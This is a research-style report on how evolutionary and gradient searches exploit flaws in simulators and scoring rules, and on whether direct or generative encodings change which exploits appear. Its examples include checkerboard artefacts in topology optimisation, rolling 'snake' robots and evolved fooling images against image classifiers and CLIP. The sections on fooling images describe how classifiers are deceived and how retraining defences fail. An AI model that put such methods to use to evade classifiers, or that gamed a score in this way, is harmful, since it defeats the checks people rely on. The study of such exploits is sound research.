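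Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two frequencies apart. The circuit depended on quirks of that chip and worked only at the temperatures in the lab. When Thompson disabled parts that seemed to be disconnected from the main circuit, it performed worse. He had not asked for a circuit that would work on other chips, so whether this was an exploit depends on what he wanted. The circuit would be useless to an engineer who needed one to manufacture. A more regular layout might have depended less on the chip's quirks.

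Exploits are therefore not always irregular. They may be irregular in tasks like Schoenauer's, where the score leaves many details of the design undetermined and sound designs are regular.

### Can selection overcome the bias?

An encoding can prevent selection from making a change even when it would raise fitness. In the target weights problem of Clune and colleagues, HyperNEAT quickly learned the value that most weights shared but failed to correct the few others over hundreds of generations. Evolution could likewise fail to find an exploit that needed a few isolated exceptions like these, however well it would have scored.

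The biomorph simulations showed that a high score helps a design only after the design has appeared. A search reaches an exploit more easily when a series of small changes leads to it and each change improves the score.

Sims' falling walkers could evolve step by step, because every increase in height improved the score. The bias toward regular designs did not prevent this, because repeating a segment was one of the easiest ways to make a creature taller.

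The collision bug may have been harder to reach, since a body gains nothing when two corners almost touch. But even this exploit might not need an irregular body. Two mirror-image limbs that swing toward each other meet in the middle with matching corners, so a symmetric body could produce this contact more often than one with two unrelated limbs. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Sims' jumpers were symmetric.

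Krcah's creatures also show how precisely selection can adjust a single part. Some of his swimmers had a tiny "fin" with no obvious purpose. It began as a large random block early in the creature's evolution and later got in the way. Mutations in this system could not remove a part, so a series of them shrank the block to the smallest allowed size and moved it where it did the least harm. If Krcah's genomes were graphs like those of Sims, a part with its own node could change this way without affecting the others.

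Repeated runs give an exploit more opportunities to appear. Cheney and colleagues used a population of 30 for 1,000 generations and repeated each experiment 35 times, or about 30,000 trials per run and one million in total. Suppose an exploit appears in one trial in 100,000. About three-quarters of the runs would never produce it, so the bias toward regular designs would seem to prevent it in a typical run. But about nine of the 35 runs would produce it, and if the researchers chose the robot with the highest score overall, they would probably choose the exploit.

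### Why the anecdotes cannot provide a rate

To compare how often exploits occur under the two encodings, researchers need to know how many runs used each encoding and how many of those runs ended in an exploit. Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes provides neither number. They asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32. They seldom say which encoding produced a design, and runs without a surprise were unlikely to be included.

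The number of exploits recorded for each encoding also depends on how often researchers use it. Veenstra, Faina and colleagues note in *Evolution and Morphogenesis of Simulated Modular Robots* that research on virtual creatures has relied on generative encodings. Suppose 90 out of 100 experiments use a generative encoding and nine of them produce an exploit, while the other ten use a direct encoding and two of them produce an exploit. Generative encodings then account for nine of the 11 exploits, although only 10% of the experiments using them produced an exploit, compared with 20% for direct encodings.

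Published papers do not show how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually report the final successful experiment and leave out the earlier failures. A researcher who fixes a simulator bug and reruns the search may never mention the exploit that revealed the bug.

A collection of surprising stories may also favour simple exploits, because a creature that somersaults makes a better story than one that depends on a dozen unrelated joint settings. The classic cases are therefore poor evidence that most exploits are simple.

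### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to have counted exploits under direct and generative encodings on the same task. Researchers have often compared the encodings, but usually by fitness. Komosinski and Rotaru-Varga compared the fitness their three encodings reached, and Veenstra and colleagues compared a direct and a generative encoding for locomotion in modular robots. Fitness scores alone can't identify exploits, because an exploit can score as well as a sound design.

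*Generating walking behaviours in legged robots* (Reeve, 1999) comes closest to counting exploits. Reeve evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot with two joints per leg and scored them by the robot's average forward speed. Each controller had 48 neurons, and every neuron connected to all the others and to every sensor and motor. Reeve ran the search 50 times with a direct encoding, in which every leg had its own genes, and 50 times with genes for only one front leg and one hind leg, whose settings the program copied to the matching legs on the other side. Each run had a population of 50 and lasted 100 generations.

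With separate genes for each leg, most robots threw themselves forward a couple of metres and then stopped moving. None of them used all four legs, and the most common speed was around 0.5 metres per second. With shared genes, more than 90% of the robots moved all four legs in a repeating pattern, and the most common speed was around 1.1 metres per second. But most of these robots moved at least partly on their knees.

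This may support the claim that generative encodings make exploits rarer, depending on which of these behaviours count as exploits. Reeve wanted robots that walk, and used trials of about five seconds because shorter ones made it hard to tell a single lunge from a repeating gait. If the lunges count, exploits were much more common with the direct encoding. But the lunges scored only about half as well as the repeating gaits, so they look more like the result of a search that got stuck than designs that exploited the scoring rule.

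The result reverses if walking on the knees counts as an exploit, because this gait was typical of the robots with shared genes. Reeve had not intended it, but the score did not penalise it and the robot had no feet. Reeve concluded that the robots could reasonably use other parts of their legs as feet. This report defines an exploit as something the experimenter would reject, so walking on the knees was probably not one. An engineer who had to protect the knees of a physical robot might disagree.

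The type of neuron also mattered. When Reeve used a simpler neuron model whose state changes gradually over time, very few controllers produced even a repeating movement. Sharing genes between matching legs was therefore not enough to produce a steady gait. Reeve suggests that the search with separate genes might have done better with more time, because it had more genes to adjust.

A weak search is an even bigger problem in the comparison by Cheney and colleagues. With the direct encoding, the best robots hardly improved over 1,000 generations and still looked much like the random robots at the start. Finding no exploits in such a search would show little about whether irregular designs are prone to them, because the search hardly produced any successful designs either. The two encodings also used different search methods, NEAT for the CPPNs and a standard genetic algorithm for the direct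 encoding, so a difference in exploits could come from the search method as well as from the encoding.

Researchers should still be able to count exploits from experiments like these. Cheney and colleagues defined six common ways of moving, such as inching and jumping, and counted how many of their robots used each one. They also publicly archived all their evolved robots, data and code. Other researchers could define exploits in advance in the same way, rerun the archived robots in a more accurate simulator and count the exploits from each encoding. The count would miss any exploits that the team had already eliminated with its repairs, and a fair comparison would also need a stronger direct search.

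## Exploits at the scale of the simulator's grid

The best evidence that an encoding can remove an exploit comes from topology optimisation, which engineers use to work out where a beam or bracket needs material. The program divides the available space into small square elements and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Each density is a separate variable, so this is a direct encoding. The program looks for the stiffest structure it can make from a limited amount of material, which means minimising the compliance c:

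c = u^T K u, where K u = F

sum of (v × ρ) over all elements ≤ V

Elements meet at points called nodes. F lists the forces on the nodes, and u lists how far the nodes move. The program computes the stiffness matrix K from the densities, and K gives the forces needed to produce any set of movements. The superscript T turns the column u into a row, so the product is a single number. Each element has a volume v and a density ρ, and V is the limit on material.

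If a single spring has a stiffness of 5, a force of 10 stretches it by 2, so c = 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. Doubling the stiffness halves the stretch and gives c = 1 × 10 × 1 = 10.

Engineers usually want every element to be either solid or empty. The common SIMP method (solid isotropic material with penalisation) therefore multiplies an element's stiffness by ρ^p, where ρ is the element's density and p is often 3. With p = 3, an element at half density uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness.

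Without further precautions, a topology optimization program often fills parts of the structure with a checkerboard of solid and empty elements. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) recounts that people once took these patterns for some kind of optimal fine structure. Díaz and Sigmund then compared the computed stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and found that the checkerboard's was artificially high, which makes the pattern a simulator exploit.

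### Why the simulator overrates a checkerboard

The simplest square elements have a node at each corner, and the movements of these nodes determine how the whole element deforms. Its edges can stretch and tilt but cannot curve. Two solid squares that touch diagonally share a node, and the simulator passes force between them through it.

The simulator wrongly gives a large checkerboard half the stiffness of a solid sheet. Suppose a load stretches the checkerboard evenly, so that every solid square pulls on its four corners. The two solid squares that meet at each node pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so the nodes stay where the even stretch put them. Each solid square then stores as much energy as it would in a solid sheet. Since only half the squares are solid, the checkerboard stores half as much energy for the same stretch, which makes it half as stiff.

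Real squares joined only at their corners would have no stiffness, because all the force would pass through points of zero width. The material around those points would give way, but a four-node element cannot deform like that.

The table compares sheets under the same load, relative to a solid sheet. All the others use half as much material.

| Sheet | Stiffness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1 | 1 |
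| Checkerboard, as simulated | 1/2 | 2 |
| Best real sheet that is equally stiff in all directions | 1/4 | 4 |
| Even half density, with p = 3 | 1/8 | 8 |
| Checkerboard, in reality | 0 | Unlimited |

The value for the best real sheet comes from the Hashin–Shtrikman bound, a theoretical limit on mixtures. For a flat sheet with a share f of solid material, the bound on stiffness is f/(3 − 2f). The simulated checkerboard's stiffness is twice this limit. Under SIMP, turning an evenly half-dense region into a checkerboard cuts its compliance to a quarter without using extra material.

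Straight bars aligned with the load can also reach half the solid's stiffness, but only in that direction. The checkerboard appears to reach it in every direction, so its advantage is greatest where forces come from several sides.

### Repairing the simulator or changing the encoding

One way to repair the simulator is to use elements with eight or nine nodes, whose edges can curve. Sigmund and Petersson report that these elements prevent most checkerboards in an older method based on composite materials. In SIMP they do so only if p is low enough (below 2.29 in one example). If a checkerboard and an even half density are equally stiff at p = 2.29, these elements still give the checkerboard 0.5^2.29, or about 20%, of the solid's stiffness. At p = 3 the even half density has only 12.5%, so the checkerboard would still be stiffer. These elements also take much more computing time.

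*Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) mentions another repair, which keeps the original squares for the design but computes their movements on a finer mesh. Each square then contains several elements and can deform near its corners.

A density filter changes the encoding instead. It replaces each element's density with a weighted average of its own density and those of nearby elements, and the simulator tests the filtered design. The weight is commonly the filter's radius minus the distance between the two elements. With a radius of 2 elements, an element's own density has a weight of 2, its four edge neighbours have 1 each, and its four diagonal neighbours have about 0.59 each.

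In a checkerboard, a solid element has solid diagonal neighbours and empty edge neighbours, so its filtered density is (2 + 2.34)/8.34 = 0.52. An empty element gets 4/8.34 = 0.48. The filter turns the checkerboard into an almost even grey, and with p = 3 its simulated stiffness falls from 1/2 to about 1/8. A bar three elements wide keeps its full density along the centre. The filter therefore sets an approximate minimum feature size. It also makes the encoding slightly generative, because each variable affects nine densities.

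Sigmund's original filter averaged the sensitivities, the estimates of how much each density affects the compliance. It changes how the search alters the structure, much as a new mutation operator would, but keeps the rule that builds the structure. Engineers can also limit the structure's perimeter, the total length of the edges between solid and empty material. An 8 by 8 checkerboard has 112 such internal edges, while a block of the same size split into a solid half and an empty half has eight. This limit adds a rule about acceptable designs, like the penalty that Brenner and colleagues placed on floating solar panels.

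Sigmund and Petersson warn against merely smoothing the picture of the finished design, because this hides the checkerboard without affecting the search that produced it. A filter inside the search removes the checkerboard's advantage, although the simulator still overrates corner contacts. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that suitable restrictions of this kind also stop checkerboards from persisting as the mesh gets finer. Filters remain in use, for example in *STORX* (2026), an open-source topology optimisation program that has a density filter because such a filter is simple, fast and compatible with several kinds of physics.

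### Densities from a neural network

A neural network can also produce the densities. The program then adjusts the network's weights, each of which affects many elements. Hoyer, Sohl-Dickstein and Greydanus (2019), in *Neural reparameterization improves structural optimization*, tested a convolutional network on 116 design tasks. The best of its runs from many starting points came within 0.5% of the best known design in 99 tasks, compared with 66 for a standard method that adjusted the densities directly. The network's designs were often simpler. For example, it produced a beam with eight supports where the standard method produced one with 18.

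Hoyer and colleagues also applied a density filter with a radius of 2, so these results do not show that the network prevented checkerboards. Dupuis and Jacot (2021) provide better evidence in *DNN-Based Topology Optimisation*. Their network took an element's coordinates and returned its density, as a CPPN does, and it avoided checkerboards without a filter. When they adjusted the densities directly, also without a filter, the search often converged on checkerboards.

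They explain the difference with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a change in the weights that alters the output at one point also alters it at another. For a network f with weights w, the kernel between points x and x′ is:

Θ(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w)

A function with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works:

f(x) = a cos(ωx) + b sin(ωx)

Θ(x, x′) = cos(ω(x − x′))

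If neighbouring elements are 1 apart and ω is 0.3, the kernel between neighbours is cos(0.3) = 0.96, compared with 1 between an element and itself. Raising one element's density therefore raises its neighbour's by nearly as much. If ω is π, the kernel between neighbours is −1, so raising one element's density lowers its neighbour's, which is how a checkerboard forms. In a direct encoding, the kernel between different elements is zero, so each element's density can change independently.

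Dupuis and Jacot proved that, for very wide networks, the kernel affects the search in the same way as a density filter. The kernel was largest for broad patterns, so the networks learned these faster than fine ones. In networks whose neurons used the function cos(ωx), a higher ω made the effective filter narrower, so the protection against grid-scale exploits depends on how the experimenter sets up the network.

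*NTopo* (2021) also used a network for the densities, but it still kept a filter. The network avoided the limits of the grid that cause checkerboards, but the search still settled on undesirable designs. Many different arrangements of material can score almost equally well, even when a network replaces the grid.

A bias toward smoothness can also make designs worse. In *Neural topology optimization*, Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2024) compared three kinds of network on 18 problems. An ordinary network, which favours broad patterns, did worse when little material was available, because good designs then needed thin bars. Networks built from sine functions could produce finer parts. *DMF-TONN* (2023) sends the coordinates through sine functions whose range of frequencies controls how fine the design can be, and *A Unified Phase-Field Fourier Neural Network Framework for Topology Optimization* (2025)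 adds high frequencies to get sharp edges. If such a network can produce parts one element wide, it may also be able to produce checkerboards.

### From gradients to evolution

These programs calculate how a small change in each variable would affect the compliance, then adjust all the variables together. Evolution does not use this information, but it would be subject to the same error because the false stiffness comes from the simulator. The simulator connects every pair of solid squares that touch at a corner, although the connection would not hold in reality. Selection could therefore accumulate these contacts one at a time, without a whole checkerboard having to appear at once.

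*Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013) reports checkerboards under both SIMP and BESO (bi-directional evolutionary structural optimisation), a method that adds and removes whole elements. Despite its name, BESO ranks elements by their sensitivities instead of breeding a population. The paper shows that the exploit does not depend on one particular search program, but it does not test evolution.

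An encoding that acts as a filter under gradient descent also makes mutations smooth. If evolution mutates every weight of a network by a small, independent random amount, the changes in density at two points are correlated in proportion to the same kernel Θ. In the example with two weights, a mutation moves neighbouring elements almost together when ω is 0.3 and in opposite directions when ω is π.

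This argument applies to small changes to the weights of a fixed network, but NEAT can also add nodes, and one new node can introduce a much finer pattern. HybrID would probably lose the protection when it switched to a direct encoding, because mutations could then change single elements.

### Smoothness and symmetry

A checkerboard is perfectly regular but as far from smooth as a pattern of solid and empty cells can be. A bias toward symmetry or repetition does nothing to discourage it. If x and y number the columns and rows of the grid, a CPPN with a single sine node can draw one of any size:

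output = sin(πx + πy + π/2)

The output is 1 when x + y is even and −1 when it is odd. The same function would produce diagonal stripes if it were evaluated on a much finer grid. The checkerboard appears because the program samples the stripes only once per cell.

CPPNs may still rarely produce checkerboards in practice. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 across 100 cells, the same pattern needs weights of about 156 on x and y. A search that starts with small weights and changes them in small steps is unlikely to reach such values quickly, though several nodes in sequence could build up a high frequency. Small weights make the CPPN's output smooth, and that smoothness would prevent the exploit.

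The mirrored encoding for the 8 by 8 grid can even make the problem worse. It can produce a checkerboard that is broken only between the two middle columns, which must match. Like every symmetric body, this design is about 4.3 billion times more likely under the mirrored encoding than under the direct one.

Smoothness does not guarantee symmetry either. Earlier researchers had found that networks with plain coordinates as inputs avoided checkerboards. When Dupuis and Jacot tested such networks on a symmetric load, the shapes came out asymmetric. They corrected this by transforming the coordinates so that the kernel depended, at least approximately, only on the distance between two points.

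Smoothness works against checkerboards because the simulator's error depends on details one element wide. It would not prevent Krcah's towers, which were large, simple shapes.

### The same problem in time

A controller can exploit rapid changes in time much as a structure can exploit fine detail in space. In *Biodiversity in Evolved Voxel-based Soft Robots*, Medvet, Bartoli and colleagues (2021) evolved flat robots made of up to 25 soft squares that expand and contract. They labelled 5,200 simulations by hand and classed 992 robots as vibrating, about 30% of those that moved forward usefully. Crawling was generally the most effective way to move, but compact vibrating robots were among the fastest.

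Medvet and colleagues thought physical copies of the vibrating robots would probably be slower, though they did not build any. They suggested that vibration evolved often because the score did not account for energy use and because the squares' controllers exchanged signals, which can produce rapid oscillations. The simulator also changed the resting length of the springs instantly, which a physical actuator cannot do. If the robots would be slow under accurate physics, their vibration is a simulator exploit.

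Reusing genes does not limit this kind of exploit. One encoding in the experiment gave every square its own controller and needed 1,150 numbers, while the other copied one controller to all the squares and needed only 70. The copied controllers are identical, but each can still change its command at every time step. Medvet and colleagues do not report how often vibration occurred under each encoding, so we cannot tell from their results whether copying made it more or less common.

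*Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) directly limited rapid movements in similar robots, because such movements might make the simulation unstable. The program updated the controller's command only every fifth time step and repeated the old one in between. The command can then complete a back-and-forth cycle at most once every ten steps, instead of once every two. At 60 steps per second, the rate in the experiment by Medvet and colleagues, this would lower the highest frequency from 30 cycles per second to six.

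The limit changes the encoding because it alters how a controller's output becomes movement, without changing the simulated springs. It rules out rapid changes, as a minimum feature size rules out small details, but a robot can still repeat the same slow contraction indefinitely. It might not have stopped the vibrating robots of Cheney and colleagues, which gained energy from errors in ground contact and did not depend on rapid commands.

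## Whether the encoding changes the kind of exploit

An encoding that blocks one exploit leaves the evaluator's other flaws in place, so the search may end in a different exploit. Two experiments are relevant because they compared encodings on the same task. In one, researchers evolved images to fool a classifier, using either a direct encoding or CPPNs. In the other, Miras evolved robots for speed, using either CPPNs or L-systems.

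### Noise and patterns

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a classifier would confidently assign to a given class. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, because people had already bred such pictures from CPPNs on the Picbreeder website, but most of their images looked like no object at all. They called these "fooling images", which are exploits by the definition used here.

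Both classifiers are now outdated. LeNet was trained to recognize handwritten digits on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to distinguish 1,000 classes, such as starfish and remote controls. For each image, a classifier gives every class a confidence score, and the scores sum to 100%. An image's fitness for a class was its confidence score for that class.

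The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the best image so far for every class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, mutated it and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image. An image that evolved for one kind of lizard could become the starting point for another.

The direct encoding had one gene per pixel for digits and three per pixel for photographs, or 196,608 genes for a 256 by 256 pixel image. Every gene began with a random value. The table gives the median confidence that evolution reached.

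| Classifier | Direct encoding | CPPNs |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 99.99% after 200 generations | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| AlexNet (photographs) | 21.59% after 20,000 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% for all real photographs and 86.7% for those it labelled correctly. A typical CPPN image therefore scored as well as a correctly labelled photograph. Directly encoded images seldom did, although they reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

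The directly encoded images looked like television static, while the CPPN images had clean shapes, stripes and grids. CPPN images classified as the digit 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 often had a horizontal bar in the lower half. The image labeled "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one labeled "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Few people would have guessed these labels from the images, but many of the labels make some sense once known.

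The two kinds of image were bound to look somewhat different, because the direct search began with noise and CPPNs rarely draw noise. The more important question is whether they depend on different weaknesses in the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a CPPN image only needs a feature that distinguishes its class from the others. Red stitching may be enough for the classifier to label an image a baseball if no other class has it, even if nothing in the image is round.

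### Repeated motifs and other networks

Many of the CPPN images repeated a single motif. The repetition might have raised the classifier's confidence, or it might have been a side effect of using CPPNs. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, and in many images the confidence fell slightly. So selection favoured the extra copies, which the encoding made easy to produce, but most of the confidence did not depend on them.

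The researchers also tested whether CPPN images evolved for one network would fool another. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their initial random weights, they gave the same label to 64.4% of the images on average. By chance, this would happen for about one image in 1,000. But both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6.1% of cases. Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. The images seem to rely partly on features that many networks respond to and partly on quirks of the network they evolved for.

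Another experiment scored each image by its average confidence across three networks of different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 90%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from every network, since none can exceed 100%, so all three networks misread those images. Averaging reduces the benefit of exploiting one network's quirks, but it offers little protection against weaknesses the networks share.

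### Training a network to reject the images

Nguyen and colleagues next tried to repair the classifiers. They added a class for fooling images, filled it with CPPN images, trained a new network and evolved images against it.

This did not work for digits. They repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks. About a quarter of the last network's training images were in the new class, but evolution still reached a median of 99.15% against it.

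For photographs, the median fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the retrained network was as accurate on real photographs as before. The new class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and retraining didn't help without this imbalance.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers showed it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the class for fooling images, because it had learned features common to CPPN images in general. In the training data, every image in that class came from a CPPN and every other image was a photograph, so the network could separate them by style, whether or not they showed a real object. Half of the images that each run supplied also came from its first generation, when they had hardly begun to fool a network.

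Retraining the classifier on CPPN images made CPPN exploits harder to evolve, but the retrained classifier also rejected pictures that people could recognise. Retraining therefore taught the classifier to reject one encoding's style as much as it repaired the classifier's weakness, and there is no reason to expect it to protect against static evolved with a direct encoding. The style of CPPN images may also explain why retraining failed with digits, since Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are harder to tell from digits than from photographs.

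### Later classifiers and longer searches

The direct encoding's low scores on AlexNet were largely due to the search. Each gene initially had a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations. From generation 15,000 on, an average offspring would have differed from its parent in fewer than one of its 196,608 genes, so the search could make very little progress in the last quarter of the run.

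In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two newer classifiers, ResNet-50 (also a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer). They first used the original budgets of 8,000 trials per class for the direct encoding and 2,000 for CPPNs, then gave both encodings 50,000 trials per class. The table shows the median confidence.

| Classifier | Direct, 8,000 trials | Direct, 50,000 trials | CPPN, 2,000 trials | CPPN, 50,000 trials |
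|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 99.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 92.41% |

With the same number of trials, the direct encoding did slightly better than CPPNs on AlexNet, clearly better on ViT-B/16 and slightly worse on ResNet-50. It was also much faster, taking about two hours to run 50,000 trials per class on AlexNet, compared with 74 hours for CPPNs. Most of the original difference in how often the two encodings produced this sort of exploit therefore came from the number of trials. The kind of exploit still differed, with the direct encoding producing dense noise and the CPPNs producing patterns.

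Gupta and colleagues also retrained each classifier to reject fooling images, changing only its last layer, which turns the features detected by earlier layers into confidences. In the next table, the CPPN results are for the original budget and the direct-encoding results are for 50,000 trials.

| Classifier | CPPN, before and after retraining | Direct, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
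| AlexNet | 90.81%, then 83.97% | 99.91%, then 99.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62%, then 60.05% | 79.51%, then 2.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48%, then 75.42% | 99.49%, then 99.95% |

The effect on CPPN images was small, whereas Nguyen and colleagues achieved a fall to 11.7% by training a whole network. The layers that Gupta and colleagues left unchanged may have lacked the features needed to recognise the CPPN style.

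ResNet-50 gives the best evidence that the two kinds of exploit differ in more than appearance. Retraining almost eliminated the noise images but did nothing to stop the patterns, so a repair that works for one encoding's exploits can fail for another's. But ResNet-50 is only one of three classifiers, and the two encodings had different budgets.

### Nearly empty images

Gupta and colleagues also wrote a simpler program, called SPOOF, that starts with a black image, changes the colour of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence rises. After 50,000 trials, median confidence was 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed. The images look like scattered coloured dots. This is also a direct encoding, because each gene sets one part of the image, but the different starting image and mutations led to a different kind of exploit.

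Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, applied a similar method to newer networks that turn images into lists of numbers for comparison. One was OpenCLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption. The program started from a white image and changed about 0.3% of the colour values. For 94.1% of the targets, the resulting image matched the intended caption better than 999 alternatives. On DINOv3, which compares images only with other images, the success rate was 85.8%.

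These images rarely fooled a second network. Those evolved for one version of OpenCLIP succeeded only 1.1% of the time on another version that divides images into larger patches. Mild compression or slight cropping also made many of them fail. The CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved transferred much better, which suggests that patterns rely more than isolated dots do on features that networks share, and less on one network's quirks. The networks and tasks differed, though, so this comparison needs a direct test.

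### When the encoding favours natural pictures

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the encoding in a way that often produced recognisable pictures. They searched for images that matched a caption according to CLIP, the type of model that OpenCLIP reproduces. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to a layer with a separate value for every pixel, and adjusted all the layers together:

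image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all layers, each enlarged to full size)

A simple example is a row of four pixels with three layers: one value for the whole row, one for each half and one for each pixel. The example leaves out the tanh function, which keeps the colours within the allowed range. If the search raises the first pixel by 3 by adjusting its three values equally, the second pixel rises by 2 and the other two rise by 1. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to change together, as they do with a density filter. The encoding biases the search without restricting it, because the finest layer can still produce any image.

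Fort and Whitaker also averaged the scores of three CLIP models and added random shifts and noise to the images. In their example, these changes gave the directly adjusted image some structure, but it became coherent only with the layered encoding. They judged this by eye and did not count how often each method succeeded. They searched by following gradients, so evolution might behave differently. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) later used the same kind of encoding to help optimised images transfer.

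The layered encoding made noise less likely, but the search could then exploit CLIP with legible writing. CLIP can recognize written words, so an image can match a caption by containing words that describe what it should show. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker lowered an image's score if it matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

An encoding learned from images can also produce exploits. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) evolved the inputs of a network that had learned to generate images, on the grounds that evolution could not search so many pixels by itself. SPOOK has since shown that changing pixels one at a time can work. The network's images fooled CLIP, and Gupta and colleagues describe them as unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions they matched.

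### Snakes and spiders

The evidence that the encoding affects the kind of robot design comes mainly from Miras. That experiment compared two generative encodings, so its results show how generative encodings can differ from each other but provide no evidence about direct encodings.

In most of the 20 runs with L-systems, evolution produced long, straight robots, which Miras calls snakes. They usually moved by rolling forward over their own bodies. In most of the 20 runs with CPPNs, it produced cross-shaped "spiders" that walked or rowed with their limbs. The spiders were more symmetric and kept their bodies steadier, but the CPPN robots were on average more than three times slower.

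The snakes satisfied the fitness function. Rolling may be acceptable in a simulation, but in a physical robot it could damage the electronics by repeatedly hitting the core against the ground. Someone who planned to build the robot might therefore reject the snake for exploiting a fitness loophole.

To separate the encoding's bias from selection for speed, Miras counted how often each shape was born in the first 49 generations, when the search rewarded only novelty. With both encodings, a few shapes appeared far more often than the rest, and many of these were simple bodies that could not move. The most common shapes were even more dominant with the CPPN than with the L-system. These counts come from one randomly chosen run for each encoding.

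The spider was among the most common CPPN shapes. An untrained CPPN often gives nearly the same output everywhere, so the program tries to put the same module in every position. If that module is a joint, the attachment rules produce a spider, and if it is a brick, the result is an immobile block. When Miras began to reward speed, the spider had an advantage because it was both common and able to move.

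Large snakes were not among the most common L-system shapes, so selection probably did more to establish them. A snake with four joints was the third most common CPPN shape, but snakes never took over in the CPPN runs.

A size limit may partly explain this. The CPPNs placed modules on a 9 by 9 grid with the core in the centre, so a straight snake could have at most nine modules. The L-systems could use up to 81 modules, and Miras describes no such grid for them. If longer snakes roll faster, the CPPNs could not have produced the fastest ones, whatever their bias.

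The results also changed with the way offspring were produced. In a second experiment, Miras generated 50 offspring from a parent and kept the one whose body was most similar to the parent's without being identical. Some L-system runs then produced walking robots with several limbs, although large snakes were still the most common result. CPPN runs still produced spiders or partial spiders. Robots from both encodings became slower. An earlier study of the same kind of robot also found that a direct encoding produced a few shapes far more often than others, so Miras does not attribute this kind of bias to generative encodings alone.

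Thomson, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks*, made a similar comparison that included a direct encoding alongside L-systems and CPPNs. They evolved flat robots to cross gentle hills and recorded the designs at which the search got stuck because 100 mutations in a row brought no improvement. With CPPNs, 34.43% of these designs moved so slowly that the simulator ended the trial early. None did with the direct encoding, and almost none did with L-systems.

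L-systems had the best typical scores, while CPPNs produced both the best and the worst final results, so on this task the two generative encodings differed from each other at least as much as from the direct one. The mutation rates also differed, from 2% for CPPNs to 16% for directly encoded bodies, which may explain part of the result. Thomson and colleagues did not classify exploits, so their experiment cannot show whether direct and generative encodings lead to different kinds of exploit.

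### Dependence on the length of the trial

A fitness function that measures speed for 30 seconds does not reward a robot for what it does afterwards. Miras therefore tested the final robots for 60 seconds. The CPPN robots' average speed hardly changed, but the L-system robots slowed by about 2 cm/s on average.

The slowdown after the first 30 seconds must have been twice as large. If a robot averages v over the first half and v − 2 over the whole minute, its average speed in the second half is:

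2(v − 2) − v = v − 4

A snake that began at 10 cm/s would thus average 6 cm/s in the second half. The score counted only movement in one direction, so a snake that gradually turned could lose speed by this measure even if it kept rolling just as fast.

The snakes could still be the better choice. If spiders move at less than a third of v, snakes stay ahead over the whole minute whenever v is above 3 cm/s. They are sure to be faster in the second half alone only if v is above 6 cm/s. Whether the snake counts as an exploit therefore depends on how long the experimenter needs the robot to run.

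In Clune and colleagues' experiment with four-legged robots, by contrast, the gaits from direct encodings tended to break down when the trial was extended. Together, the two experiments suggest that regularity over time is the important property. If each cycle of movement returns a robot to the same posture and heading, the next cycle will cover the same distance. HyperNEAT and Miras's CPPNs often produced such gaits, but L-systems can reuse parts of the body without producing steady movement.

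Longer trials make it harder to score well with a movement that works only once. In *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, a 2020 study of simulated robots, each trial lasted 60 seconds. The robots first lay still for about nine seconds so that they could not gain distance by bouncing when the simulator dropped them. They then moved for eight full cycles, so a single lunge would add little to the total distance.

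Long trials take a lot of time when a search tests thousands of robots. Retesting only the winners in long trials takes much less time and would reveal designs that soon slow down or fall, but it cannot steer evolution away from them.

### From classifiers to physics simulators

Classifiers and physics simulators are both reliable only for some designs. AlexNet learned from photographs, and a simulator's approximations hold only for certain speeds, sizes and contacts. In both cases, a search can probably move beyond the reliable designs in many ways, with the encoding affecting which it tries first.

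How easily direct encodings fool image classifiers is probably weak evidence of how often they would exploit a simulator. Many single pixels can slightly raise a classifier's confidence, so even a simple search can build up an exploit from small gains. Some simulator exploits, such as checkerboards, can also build up this way, but others, such as the one that used Sims' collision bug, may not.

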